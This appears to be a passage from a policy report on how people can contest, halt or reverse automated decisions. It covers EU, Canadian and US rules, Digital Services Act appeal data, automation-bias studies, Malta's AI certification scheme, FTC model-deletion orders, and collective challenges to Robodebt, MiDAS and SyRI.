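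Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest in two ways. The first is whether the right sets precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline, or a general standard, such as "suitable measures". The second is whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right to a particular result. Article 22 is mostly a procedural standard. It lets the applicant contest the refusal but gives little detail on how the bank must handle the challenge or when she should win.

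A standard can adapt to new technology, but the company is the first to interpret it. Precise rules are easier for an applicant to enforce, but a company can follow every step and still reject every appeal. A substantive right avoids that problem. For example, a law could require a lender to reconsider an application without counting a disputed debt, unless the lender could prove that the applicant owed it.

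### Canada, California and Colorado

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal institutions since 2019. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, an institution must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels based on its possible effects. The institution must publish the assessment, tell people that it uses automation, and explain to them how and why it reached a decision. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

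The institution must also tell people how to challenge the decision, but the Directive relies on existing appeal routes. It was amended in June 2025, and older systems had until June 2026 to comply. It would cover a person refused a federal benefit, but not one refused a loan by a private bank.

California's rules apply to larger private businesses. Those that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the word "solely" in Article 22.

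The business must give notice and explain its use of the technology on request. It must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Lending is on the list of significant decisions, but California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal financial-privacy law, which removes much of the protection for loan applicants. They still have older rights under federal credit law, which requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal and credit agencies to investigate disputed records.

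Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

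Colorado's new law applies when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about lending, so a refusal signed by an employee is more likely to be covered than it would be under Article 22. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains that people can correct inaccurate personal data after an adverse decision and, in some cases, obtain human review. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that the law exempts many of the organisations likely to use such systems. Individuals cannot sue under the law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that was in the Act it replaces. The state has therefore kept some individual remedies but removed a protection for people who never complain.

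| | Canada | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal institutions | Larger businesses, with an exemption for much financial data | Organisations making consequential decisions, with many exemptions |
| What role the system must play | It makes or supports the decision | It replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | It materially influences the decision |
| What the person can obtain | An explanation and details of existing appeal routes | An explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal in many cases | Correction of data and, in some cases, human review |
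| Who enforces the rules | The federal government | The state privacy agency and the Attorney General | The Attorney General |

### Appeals by the million

The Digital Services Act provides the largest body of evidence on how appeals work. Under Article 20, users can complain to a platform that removes their post, suspends their account or refuses to remove something they reported. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions in two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

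Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a parliamentary question from January 2026 about how the Commission enforces this ban. People could review all the complaints if each review were brief. The complaints averaged about 226,000 a day across all platforms, so spending a minute on each would take about 470 people working eight hours every day. A minute may be enough to recognise a harmless holiday photograph, but probably not to judge satire in its political context.

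A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21. National regulators had certified eleven of these bodies by September 2026. The platform must engage with the chosen body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that reviews platforms' decisions, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, compared with nearly 10,000 in its first ten months or so (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). When it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

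That does not mean platforms were wrong in three-quarters of the 43,000 disputes. Some fall outside the body's remit, and in many others the platform does not supply the content. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. This is a particular problem with account suspensions. Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions in the year to March 2026 but decided fewer than 150 after reviewing case material. People who pursue a second appeal probably also have stronger cases than those who give up.

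When a platform supplies no information, a dispute settlement body may rule for the user by default. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports the 2025 results of User Rights, a Berlin body where two of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in cases about restricted content where it needed to see the material, 66% of its decisions were based on a lack of information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it found the platform's assessment wrong in 72.1% of cases, which is better evidence than the 84.4% figure of how often platforms made mistakes.

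Even when a dispute settlement body sides with the user, the platform often does not follow its decision. User Rights, one such body, calculated how often platforms ended up treating content as it had recommended, including cases where it agreed with the platform. TikTok did so in almost 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. Appeals Centre Europe says it remains unclear how far platforms carry out its decisions. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study that the European Commission published in November 2026, lists implementation among five problem areas but does not assess whether the largest platforms comply with the law.

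Restoring a post also costs a platform little, while a bank that reverses a loan refusal takes on a financial risk. The 30% reversal rate may therefore be higher than a lender's would be.

### Do human reviewers defer to the system?

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer simply accepts the machine's decision. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the relevant events, while those with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid missed them.

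Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
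| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment closer to the loan case. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

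Other studies found less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, however, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group.

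*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override recommendations based on wrong scores, even though they could not see the correct ones. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

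In most of these experiments, people saw the machine's advice while making a first decision and had no particular reason to doubt it. A reviewer on appeal knows that someone disputes the result, and may have a letter from the real debtor's bank. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much reviewers would defer to the machine in a well-run appeal. They are a better guide to appeals in which the reviewer sees only the original file and score.

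A lender can reduce the problem by having reviewers assess each application before seeing the score, then write down reasons for any difference. The lender could also test its reviewers by adding 50 files with known errors to their normal work. If they catch only ten, the review isn't working. Reversal rates can't replace this test, because a low rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers uphold every decision.

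*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting the algorithm. This would allow an auditor to check human review.

### Who has the time to appeal?

Individual rights depend on people using them, and most do not. The American health-policy organisation KFF examined refusals, made by people as well as by automated systems, at private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a publicly funded programme mainly for older people. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals, so appeals changed fewer than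 10% of all refusals. The unchallenged refusals may have been better justified, but if a quarter of them were wrong, the uncorrected errors would outnumber the corrected ones by more than two to one.

To appeal, the loan applicant has to understand the explanation, find evidence about a debt she never had, and perhaps wait months for an answer. Someone with savings can take another loan in the meantime or hire a lawyer, while someone who needs the money for rent may have to accept a worse loan. If people with more money appeal more often, a bank could correct errors mainly for its wealthier applicants.

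Free appeals remove one obstacle, and the Article 21 bodies currently charge users nothing. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue that this encourages quantity over quality, because the platform pays whether it wins or loses. They draw on their experience with a working group of online platforms. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which complainants paid a fee, refunded only if they won, and the outside appeal process made moderation more accurate.

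A refundable fee would deter some hopeless disputes. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible in 2025, about half of them because the dispute fell outside Article 21. But many of those users may have misunderstood the rules, which clearer instructions could fix more cheaply. The experiment also made decisions binding on the platform. Meta usually ignores the decisions its users would be paying for, and fewer than 7% of User Rights complainants on its platforms got what they wanted.

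Organisations can do some of the work for people. Hughes reports that three European groups filed more than 1,000 disputes about content that platforms had left online after someone reported it. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 68% of the decisions it could review. The groups could show regulators a pattern that one user would have missed. However, most of the offending posts stayed up because the platforms did not carry out the decisions. People can also pool their claims in a group lawsuit.

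Another remedy is to apply one successful appeal to everyone with the same problem. If the loan applicant proves that the agency mixed up two people with the same name and date of birth, the agency could search its database for similar mix-ups, correct them, and ask lenders to reconsider any resulting refusals. The other applicants would not need to know that anything had gone wrong. Article 22 does not require the agency to do this.

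## Who can halt a running system or undo its effects?

A successful appeal changes one decision while the system goes on making others. To stop the system, someone needs both the power to switch it off and software that allows it. Malta designed an AI certification scheme that required both, along with repeated audits. In the United States, a regulator has ordered companies to delete models or stop using them, often long after the harm began.

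### How Malta certified a system

Malta created its Digital Innovation Authority in 2018, at first mainly to certify blockchain software, and extended certification to AI the next year. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) call the scheme the first of its kind that a national authority had put into practice. They had a stake in it, since three of the six held senior posts at the Authority and two worked for KPMG, one of the firms the Authority approved as auditors.

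Certification was voluntary unless another authority required it. Malta's financial regulator required cryptocurrency businesses to be audited under the scheme, and the health authority required an audit of the national COVID-19 tracing app. Ellul and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that the law should regulate activities, such as insurance, whether a person or a program carries them out.

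To get a certificate for a model that decides loan applications, for example, a lender first had to write a blueprint describing the system's purpose, data, algorithms, expected accuracy, limitations and ways of failing. It also had to give users the main points in plain English. If the system later behaved differently from this description, the English text prevailed in law over the code. A lender that promised to ignore applicants' home addresses could not defend itself by pointing out that its software used them.

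An approved auditor, whom the lender chose and paid, then carried out a "Type 1" audit, which was mainly a review of the code to check that it matched the blueprint. A later "Type 2" audit used live data and records of the system's operation to check whether the earlier assurances still held.

The documents differ on when later audits should happen. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), a consultation draft, called for a Type 2 audit about six months after launch and then every year. Ellul and colleagues describe a follow-up audit after every material change and at each two-year renewal. On the two-year schedule, a fault that began at a random time, without any change to the system, would run for a year on average before the next audit.

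The draft's broad definition of material changes included alterations to the software, algorithms, data or training sets that the auditor had checked, and any development that might affect third parties. Retraining the loan model would therefore count, even if the lender had planned it from the start. A recession that changed who applied for loans probably would not, because the lender had altered nothing.

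Two pieces of software had to monitor the system between audits. The "harness" compared its inputs and outputs with limits stated in the blueprint. For example, if the loan model normally refused 20% of applicants, the harness might raise an alarm at 35% and send the refusals to staff. The "forensic node" recorded in real time the inputs, outputs and any available data on how the system had reached a result, which auditors and authorities could use later.

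A harness detects only breaches of its set limits, so a limit on the overall ratio between groups would not have caught the disparities in pymetrics's individual jobs. The Authority also allowed developers to omit the harness if they justified the omission and explained how they would otherwise monitor and contain the system.

### The technical administrator

The scheme's most unusual feature was the technical administrator, a person or company that had to be able to intervene at any time. Ellul and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps learning after release and starts to discriminate. The administrator had to be able to halt such a system and restore an older model, so the developer had to regularly save snapshots of the model. Where necessary, the administrator also had to limit or reverse users' losses.

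The 2019 draft named two reasons to intervene: a material cause of loss to any user and a material breach of law. If the administrator had no good excuse for failing to act, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority could step in. The Authority's *Technical Administrator Guidelines* (2018), another consultation draft, required the administrator to report every intervention to the Authority immediately and keep a record that an auditor could check.

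The Authority could call on the administrator, and so could another authority or the law, for example through a court judgment. People affected by the system could not do so directly. A borrower who was refused a loan would first have had to convince an official or a judge. A rejected job applicant might have been in an even weaker position, because the user of a hiring filter is arguably the employer, and losses to non-users did not count. In that case, the applicant would have had to show a breach of law.

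The administrator also had a conflict of interest. The system's owner chose the administrator from an official register, and the 2019 draft allowed the owner to appoint an employee. An employee who switched off the loan model would cost the lender business, much as an auditor who writes a critical report may lose a client. The Authority could remove a negligent administrator from the register, but only if it learned of the failure.

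Both drafts let the Authority certify a system that nobody could halt, if the owner justified the exception. The certificate had to state the limitation, and the owner had to disclose it in the terms of service. This exception made sense for some blockchain software, which runs on many computers that no single person controls. A lender that runs a model on its own servers would have a much weaker case for it.

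Even an administrator who is willing to halt a system may be too slow. Ellul and colleagues mention Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $460 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. At that rate, a ten-minute search for the right person could have cost over $70 million. Failures this fast need an automatic halt, but a person can still deal with a model that wrongly refuses a few loans each day.

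### What became of the scheme

There appears to be no public count of the AI systems that Malta certified, or public record of an administrator halting one or restoring an older model. Ellul and colleagues do not name a certified AI system. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technical Administrators* page lists no registered administrator, although one may have been registered in the past.

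The price may have discouraged applicants. Lovin Malta, a news site, reported a certification fee of €40,000, with renewal after two years, and applicants also had to hire the auditor. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority recognised that the barrier to entry was high and, according to Mondaq's *MDIA Launches Consultation on Technology Driven ITA Sandbox*, proposed a separate programme to make its audits accessible to start-ups. The Authority once had five approved auditing firms, including PwC, KPMG and BDO, but its *System Auditors* page now lists one.

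In December 2023 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority issued a successor, the *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023). It has four levels, from a self-assessment questionnaire to a full audit, and the top-level certificate lasts one year. Systems above the lowest level still normally need tamper-proof logs with enough information to allow an intervention after a serious loss or breach of law. But they no longer need a technical administrator, the person who would intervene, unless the Authority specifically demands one.

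*AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national policies, lists the original AI scheme as inactive and complete. The role of technical administrator still exists, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Recognitions* page describes how to apply for it.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026), issued in April under the new framework, recognises the environment ministry's "Smart Utilities" AI pilot for completing the second-lowest level of assessment. The assessment covered privacy and security, change management, organisational structures and ethics. The document states that it is not a licence or an approval to operate. The Authority can withdraw the mark, but withdrawal alone would not oblige the ministry to switch anything off.

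Malta's experience gives little evidence about whether a standing power to halt AI systems reduces harm. A voluntary scheme is also a poor test, because a company that expects its system to need a forced shutdown has the most reason not to join.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, investigates a company, accuses it of an unfair or deceptive practice, and usually negotiates an order that binds it for years. The FTC has nobody standing by to stop a company's system. Since 2019, some of its orders have required companies to destroy models as well as data, so that they don't keep the benefit of data they had no right to use.

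In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. Both orders depended on how the company had obtained or used people's data, so the same reasoning would not apply to a lender that trained its model on lawful data and then wrongly refused people loans.

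In a complaint against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, the FTC alleged that the company used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow innocent customers, search them or call the police. In one case, they searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterwards.

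In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for security or surveillance. It had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that held them to do the same. The order also required Rite Aid to test and monitor any other biometric surveillance systems, notify people, investigate complaints, and stop using any system whose risks it could not control. These conditions combine repeated checks with a duty to halt, as Malta's scheme did, but they apply only to a company that has already faced enforcement action.

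The ban did not stop a running system. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the programme more than three years earlier. The settlement did not compensate the shoppers, and deleting their photographs could not undo any searches. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, about three years before the ban would have ended.

The FTC later issued further orders and cancelled one of them. In 2024 it required the security-software company Avast to delete browsing data it had passed to a subsidiary, along with any algorithms the subsidiary had derived from the data. Avast also had to pay $16.5 million, which the FTC planned to return to customers. The same year, the FTC barred Rytr from selling an AI service for writing customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, saying it unduly burdened innovation. A ban that depends on a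 regulator's discretion can end when the regulator's policy changes, even if the product stays the same.

Members of the public can report a company to the FTC but cannot compel the agency to investigate or seek an order. They face a similar limit with the withdrawal powers in the EU's AI Act, though they can sometimes ask a court to halt a system themselves.

### What a rollback needs

The lender can obey an order to restore an earlier version of its model only if it has kept a copy of that version and everything else that shaped its decisions, such as the approval threshold and the code that prepares applicants' data. If the lender rents the model from a supplier, it also needs the supplier to keep the old version available, and Facchini's repeated audit suggests that it cannot count on this.

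Restoring an older version of a model does not always help. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, the inputs deteriorated while the models stayed the same, so there was no earlier version worth restoring. The lender should therefore test the old model on recent applications before switching back.

The lender also needs a record of each decision that includes the data as the system received them, the result, the date, the model version and any change an employee made. Without the version number, it cannot tell which applicants the faulty model assessed. It has to keep these records long enough for an auditor to find the fault. If audits take place every two years and the lender deletes its records after one year, it may be unable to identify half the people affected. The GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal data, so the lender has to justify how long it keeps the records and protect them.

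People have to make the decisions while the system is off. They need training, access to the files and enough practice to work without the model's recommendation. A bank that dismissed its loan officers after automating their work may have to stop lending if it halts the model.

The lender must then find everyone affected, including people who never complained. It can run the corrected model on the stored applications and list the applicants whose results change. If the faulty version made 40,000 decisions and re-scoring turns 1,200 refusals into approvals, the lender can contact those 1,200 people. But if the fault was in the data, such as another person's debts in an applicant's file, the corrected model will repeat the error until somebody fixes the file. The records also won't include people who gave up before they finished applying.

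Re-scoring may show that the faulty model approved some people it should have refused. Reversing those approvals could harm borrowers who have already spent the money. An order to undo a system's effects therefore needs to specify which people's cases it reopens.

Deleting a model too soon can make redress harder. If a regulator had ordered pymetrics to destroy its models, for example, Bommasani and colleagues could not have had past applicants rescored. It would be safer to stop using the model at once, keep a sealed copy while investigators identify the people it harmed, and then delete it.

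### What a restored model cannot undo

Restoring an earlier model changes only future decisions. Suppose a welfare system wrongly stops a family's benefit of €800 a month, and the agency restores the earlier model after five months. The agency still owes the family €4,000. It can calculate and pay that sum, but the family may have already borrowed at high interest or lost its flat. The debt would need separate compensation, and the agency may have no way to return the flat.

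A lost job is harder to restore because someone else may now have it, and dismissing that person would move the harm to someone who did nothing wrong. The employer could offer the rejected applicant an interview for the next vacancy or pay compensation, but it may not know how much the applicant lost. If a filter wrongly excluded 50 people when filling one job, at most one of them would have been hired, and nobody can be sure which. The same uncertainty applies to the recommendations that Black applicants missed in the pymetrics study, since most recommended applicants would not have been hired.

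The effects can also spread to other organisations. When a credit agency restores its old scoring model, banks do not automatically reconsider the applications they refused based on the faulty scores. Malta's administrator might have been able to reverse a payment within the certified system, but had no evident power over other companies' decisions.

### The cost of a wrongful halt

Halting a system also does harm if nothing was wrong with it. Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications a day, and there is a 30% chance that it has a fault that makes it wrongly refuse 50 applicants a day. The expected number of wrongful refusals is 30% of 50, or 15 a day. A full halt would prevent them but delay all 1,000 decisions.

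Holding back only the refusals prevents the same errors. Suppose a sound system would refuse 200 people a day, so the faulty one refuses 250. The organisation would hold back an average of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 250 = 215 decisions a day, and the other applicants would receive their approvals as usual. If an employee needs 20 minutes per case and works eight hours a day, the options compare as follows.

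| Response | Decisions delayed per day | Expected wrongful refusals per day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Review refusals before sending them | 215 | 0 | 9 |
| Halt the whole system | 1,000 | 0 | 42 |

A full halt delays about 67 decisions for each wrongful refusal it prevents, while a hold on refusals delays about 14. If one wrongful refusal does as much harm as 30 delays, only the hold is worthwhile. These figures are based on staff catching every error, but they are likely to miss some if they can see the machine's decision and tend to defer to it. With fewer than nine reviewers, a backlog would build up and the delays would get longer each day.

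The hold can be short, because a reviewer can test for the fault by checking a sample of the refusals. In the faulty system, 50 of the 250 refusals, or one in five, are wrong. If the reviewer checks 20 of these refusals at random, the chance of finding no error is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If all 20 are correct, the probability of a fault falls from 30% to about 0.5%, and the organisation can release the rest. One employee can do this check in a day. This assumes that a sound system makes almost no wrongful refusals. If it normally makes some, the reviewer needs a larger sample to distinguish it from a faulty one.

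If a medical system wrongly clears patients who need treatment, the hospital should hold back the clearances. If a system is about to stop an existing benefit, holding back the decision means continuing to pay, which protects the claimant but may cost the agency money it can't recover. A full halt makes sense when every output is suspect, or when the system acts before anyone can review its decisions.

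Sample checks take little staff time, so they could also be a way to involve affected people, who had no direct access to Malta's administrator. A rule could require the organisation to check 20 refusals whenever it received a set number of complaints, and to hold back all refusals if it found more errors than expected. If nine out of ten such checks were false alarms, the organisation would spend about ten working days of one employee's time for each real fault it found. If complainants could halt the whole system instead, each day of a false alarm would delay 1,000 decisions, and a competitor or fraudster could shut the system down.

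## What happened when affected people fought harmful systems together?

People harmed by the same system can share a lawyer, compare their cases and prove a pattern that none of them could prove alone. Benefit claimants and their supporters did this in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and the governments there eventually stopped the systems. By then, Australia and Michigan had used theirs to make false or unlawful claims against tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Two Dutch cities also dropped their own fraud-detection models, one after an audit and the other after a trial run. A California lawsuit over hiring software is still undecided.

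### Robodebt in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review, often a whole year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system usually raised a debt.

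Averaging fails for people with irregular work. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits only in the other half, when she earns nothing. The system spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights and records $500 of income in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. The government then demands $2,600 plus a 10% penalty, although she reported her income correctly and received what the law allowed.

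A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, examined how this happened. Its overview, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), reproduced by Tasmanian Times, explains that staff used to review about 20,000 suspicious files a year and ask employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff time as possible. Its designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. People had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

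In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected most debts to be based on unchecked averages. It launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or consulting any outside group with an interest in welfare.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

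People who appealed could win without affecting anyone else's debt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled against debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the department felt free to reject the reasoning in these decisions and continued averaging.

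The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, did not stop the scheme either. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, but the Royal Commission later found that officials had used deception to influence the Ombudsman's report. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials "fobbed off" the concerns, according to passages of the commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

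Deanna Amato's individual court case succeeded where the appeals had failed. BTW Media explains that the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not establish her debt, and consented to court orders in her favour. The scheme ended the same month, November 2019. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, also began that month. It probably came too late to be the main reason the scheme ended, but it led to compensation.

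According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it reduced the debts based on averaged income to zero and began repaying what it had collected.

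The class action first produced a settlement of about A$112 million. Justice Murphy approved it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), but saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the system was unlawful. The Royal Commission then used its legal powers to obtain more than 958,000 documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action relied on this evidence to challenge the settlement. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026.

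Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

Claimants had to register for the new settlement, and about 116,000 did. One objector argued that many vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. Any leftover compensation money goes back to the government.

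The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations (2023), including that the government consult the main welfare advocacy groups before changing the social security system and consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney, the former tribunal member, finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

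### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS checked unemployment claims for fraud and could find a claimant guilty without any employee reading the file. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the agency was under financial pressure after the recession. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had warned that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

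The state later acknowledged that 93% of the system's findings that no human had reviewed were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000 made between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS also searched claims from as far back as 2007, so people had to defend answers they had given years earlier, as in Australia.

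The state could have found this fault with a simple audit. If an auditor had picked ten unreviewed findings at random, about nine would have been wrong. The number of fraud findings had also jumped as soon as the system started, which should have prompted someone to look.

State auditors and claimants put pressure on the agency at about the same time. The agency began requiring employees to review fraud findings shortly before a critical report from Michigan's Auditor General, according to press coverage quoted by Boing Boing (2016). Claimants were also suing by 2015, so it is hard to tell whether the audit or the lawsuits mattered more. Settling one lawsuit led to a wider review of past findings, and a lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to have findings reversed.

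Compensation took much longer. Claimants brought a class action over the money the state had seized, and the state fought it until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, a judge gave final approval 15 months later, more than eight years after the suit began.

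Many people could not claim a share of the settlement because it covered only those from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Public, 2022; newspaper report in the AI Incident Database). The cut-off reflects a Michigan rule that gives people six months to notify the state of such a claim, which is little time for someone who does not yet know that thousands of others have the same problem.

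Four claimants also sued the companies that had designed and sold the software. They settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

### How a Dutch coalition ended SyRI

In 2014 the Dutch government began using SyRI ("system risk indication"), which combined personal data from several government databases to flag people to be investigated for benefit or tax fraud. The country's data-protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had raised major objections, according to *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020).

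Residents could not see how SyRI assessed them, so few could have brought a case about their own treatment. Organisations instead challenged the law behind the system, which meant nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged them. The court record (2020) lists human-rights and privacy groups, an association of health practices, two individuals and the national clients' council, which represents people who receive benefits.

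On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis but did not award compensation to the people the system had flagged. It also applied only to SyRI. Rotterdam, for example, stopped using SyRI but kept running its own fraud model.

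### Automated rules and machine learning

Robodebt applied a formula that officials had chosen. It did not use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who describes Robodebt as "not technically an AI system" but thinks its lessons may still be relevant to AI regulation. The faulty MiDAS findings also appear to have come mainly from fixed rules. SyRI is harder to classify. The government told the court that SyRI did not learn from data but kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check this.

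These three cases are therefore poor evidence about drift. The error in Robodebt's averaging was present from the start and did not change, so a competent check before launch could have found it.

In both Australia and Michigan, the agency treated a computer's output as proof, made people disprove it, and took their money before anyone had checked. These cases mainly show how organisations use automated decisions. An agency could treat a machine-learning model's output the same way, and the model's complexity would make the output harder to dispute. The Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Workday cases provide more direct evidence about machine learning.

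### Rotterdam's audit

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting company Accenture helped build it. According to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments. PS News (2023) adds that the city trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. If investigators had searched some groups more thoroughly than others, the model could learn to flag those groups more often.

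The city's own audit office, the Rekenkamer, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology") in April 2021. The report warned that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy for another characteristic, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

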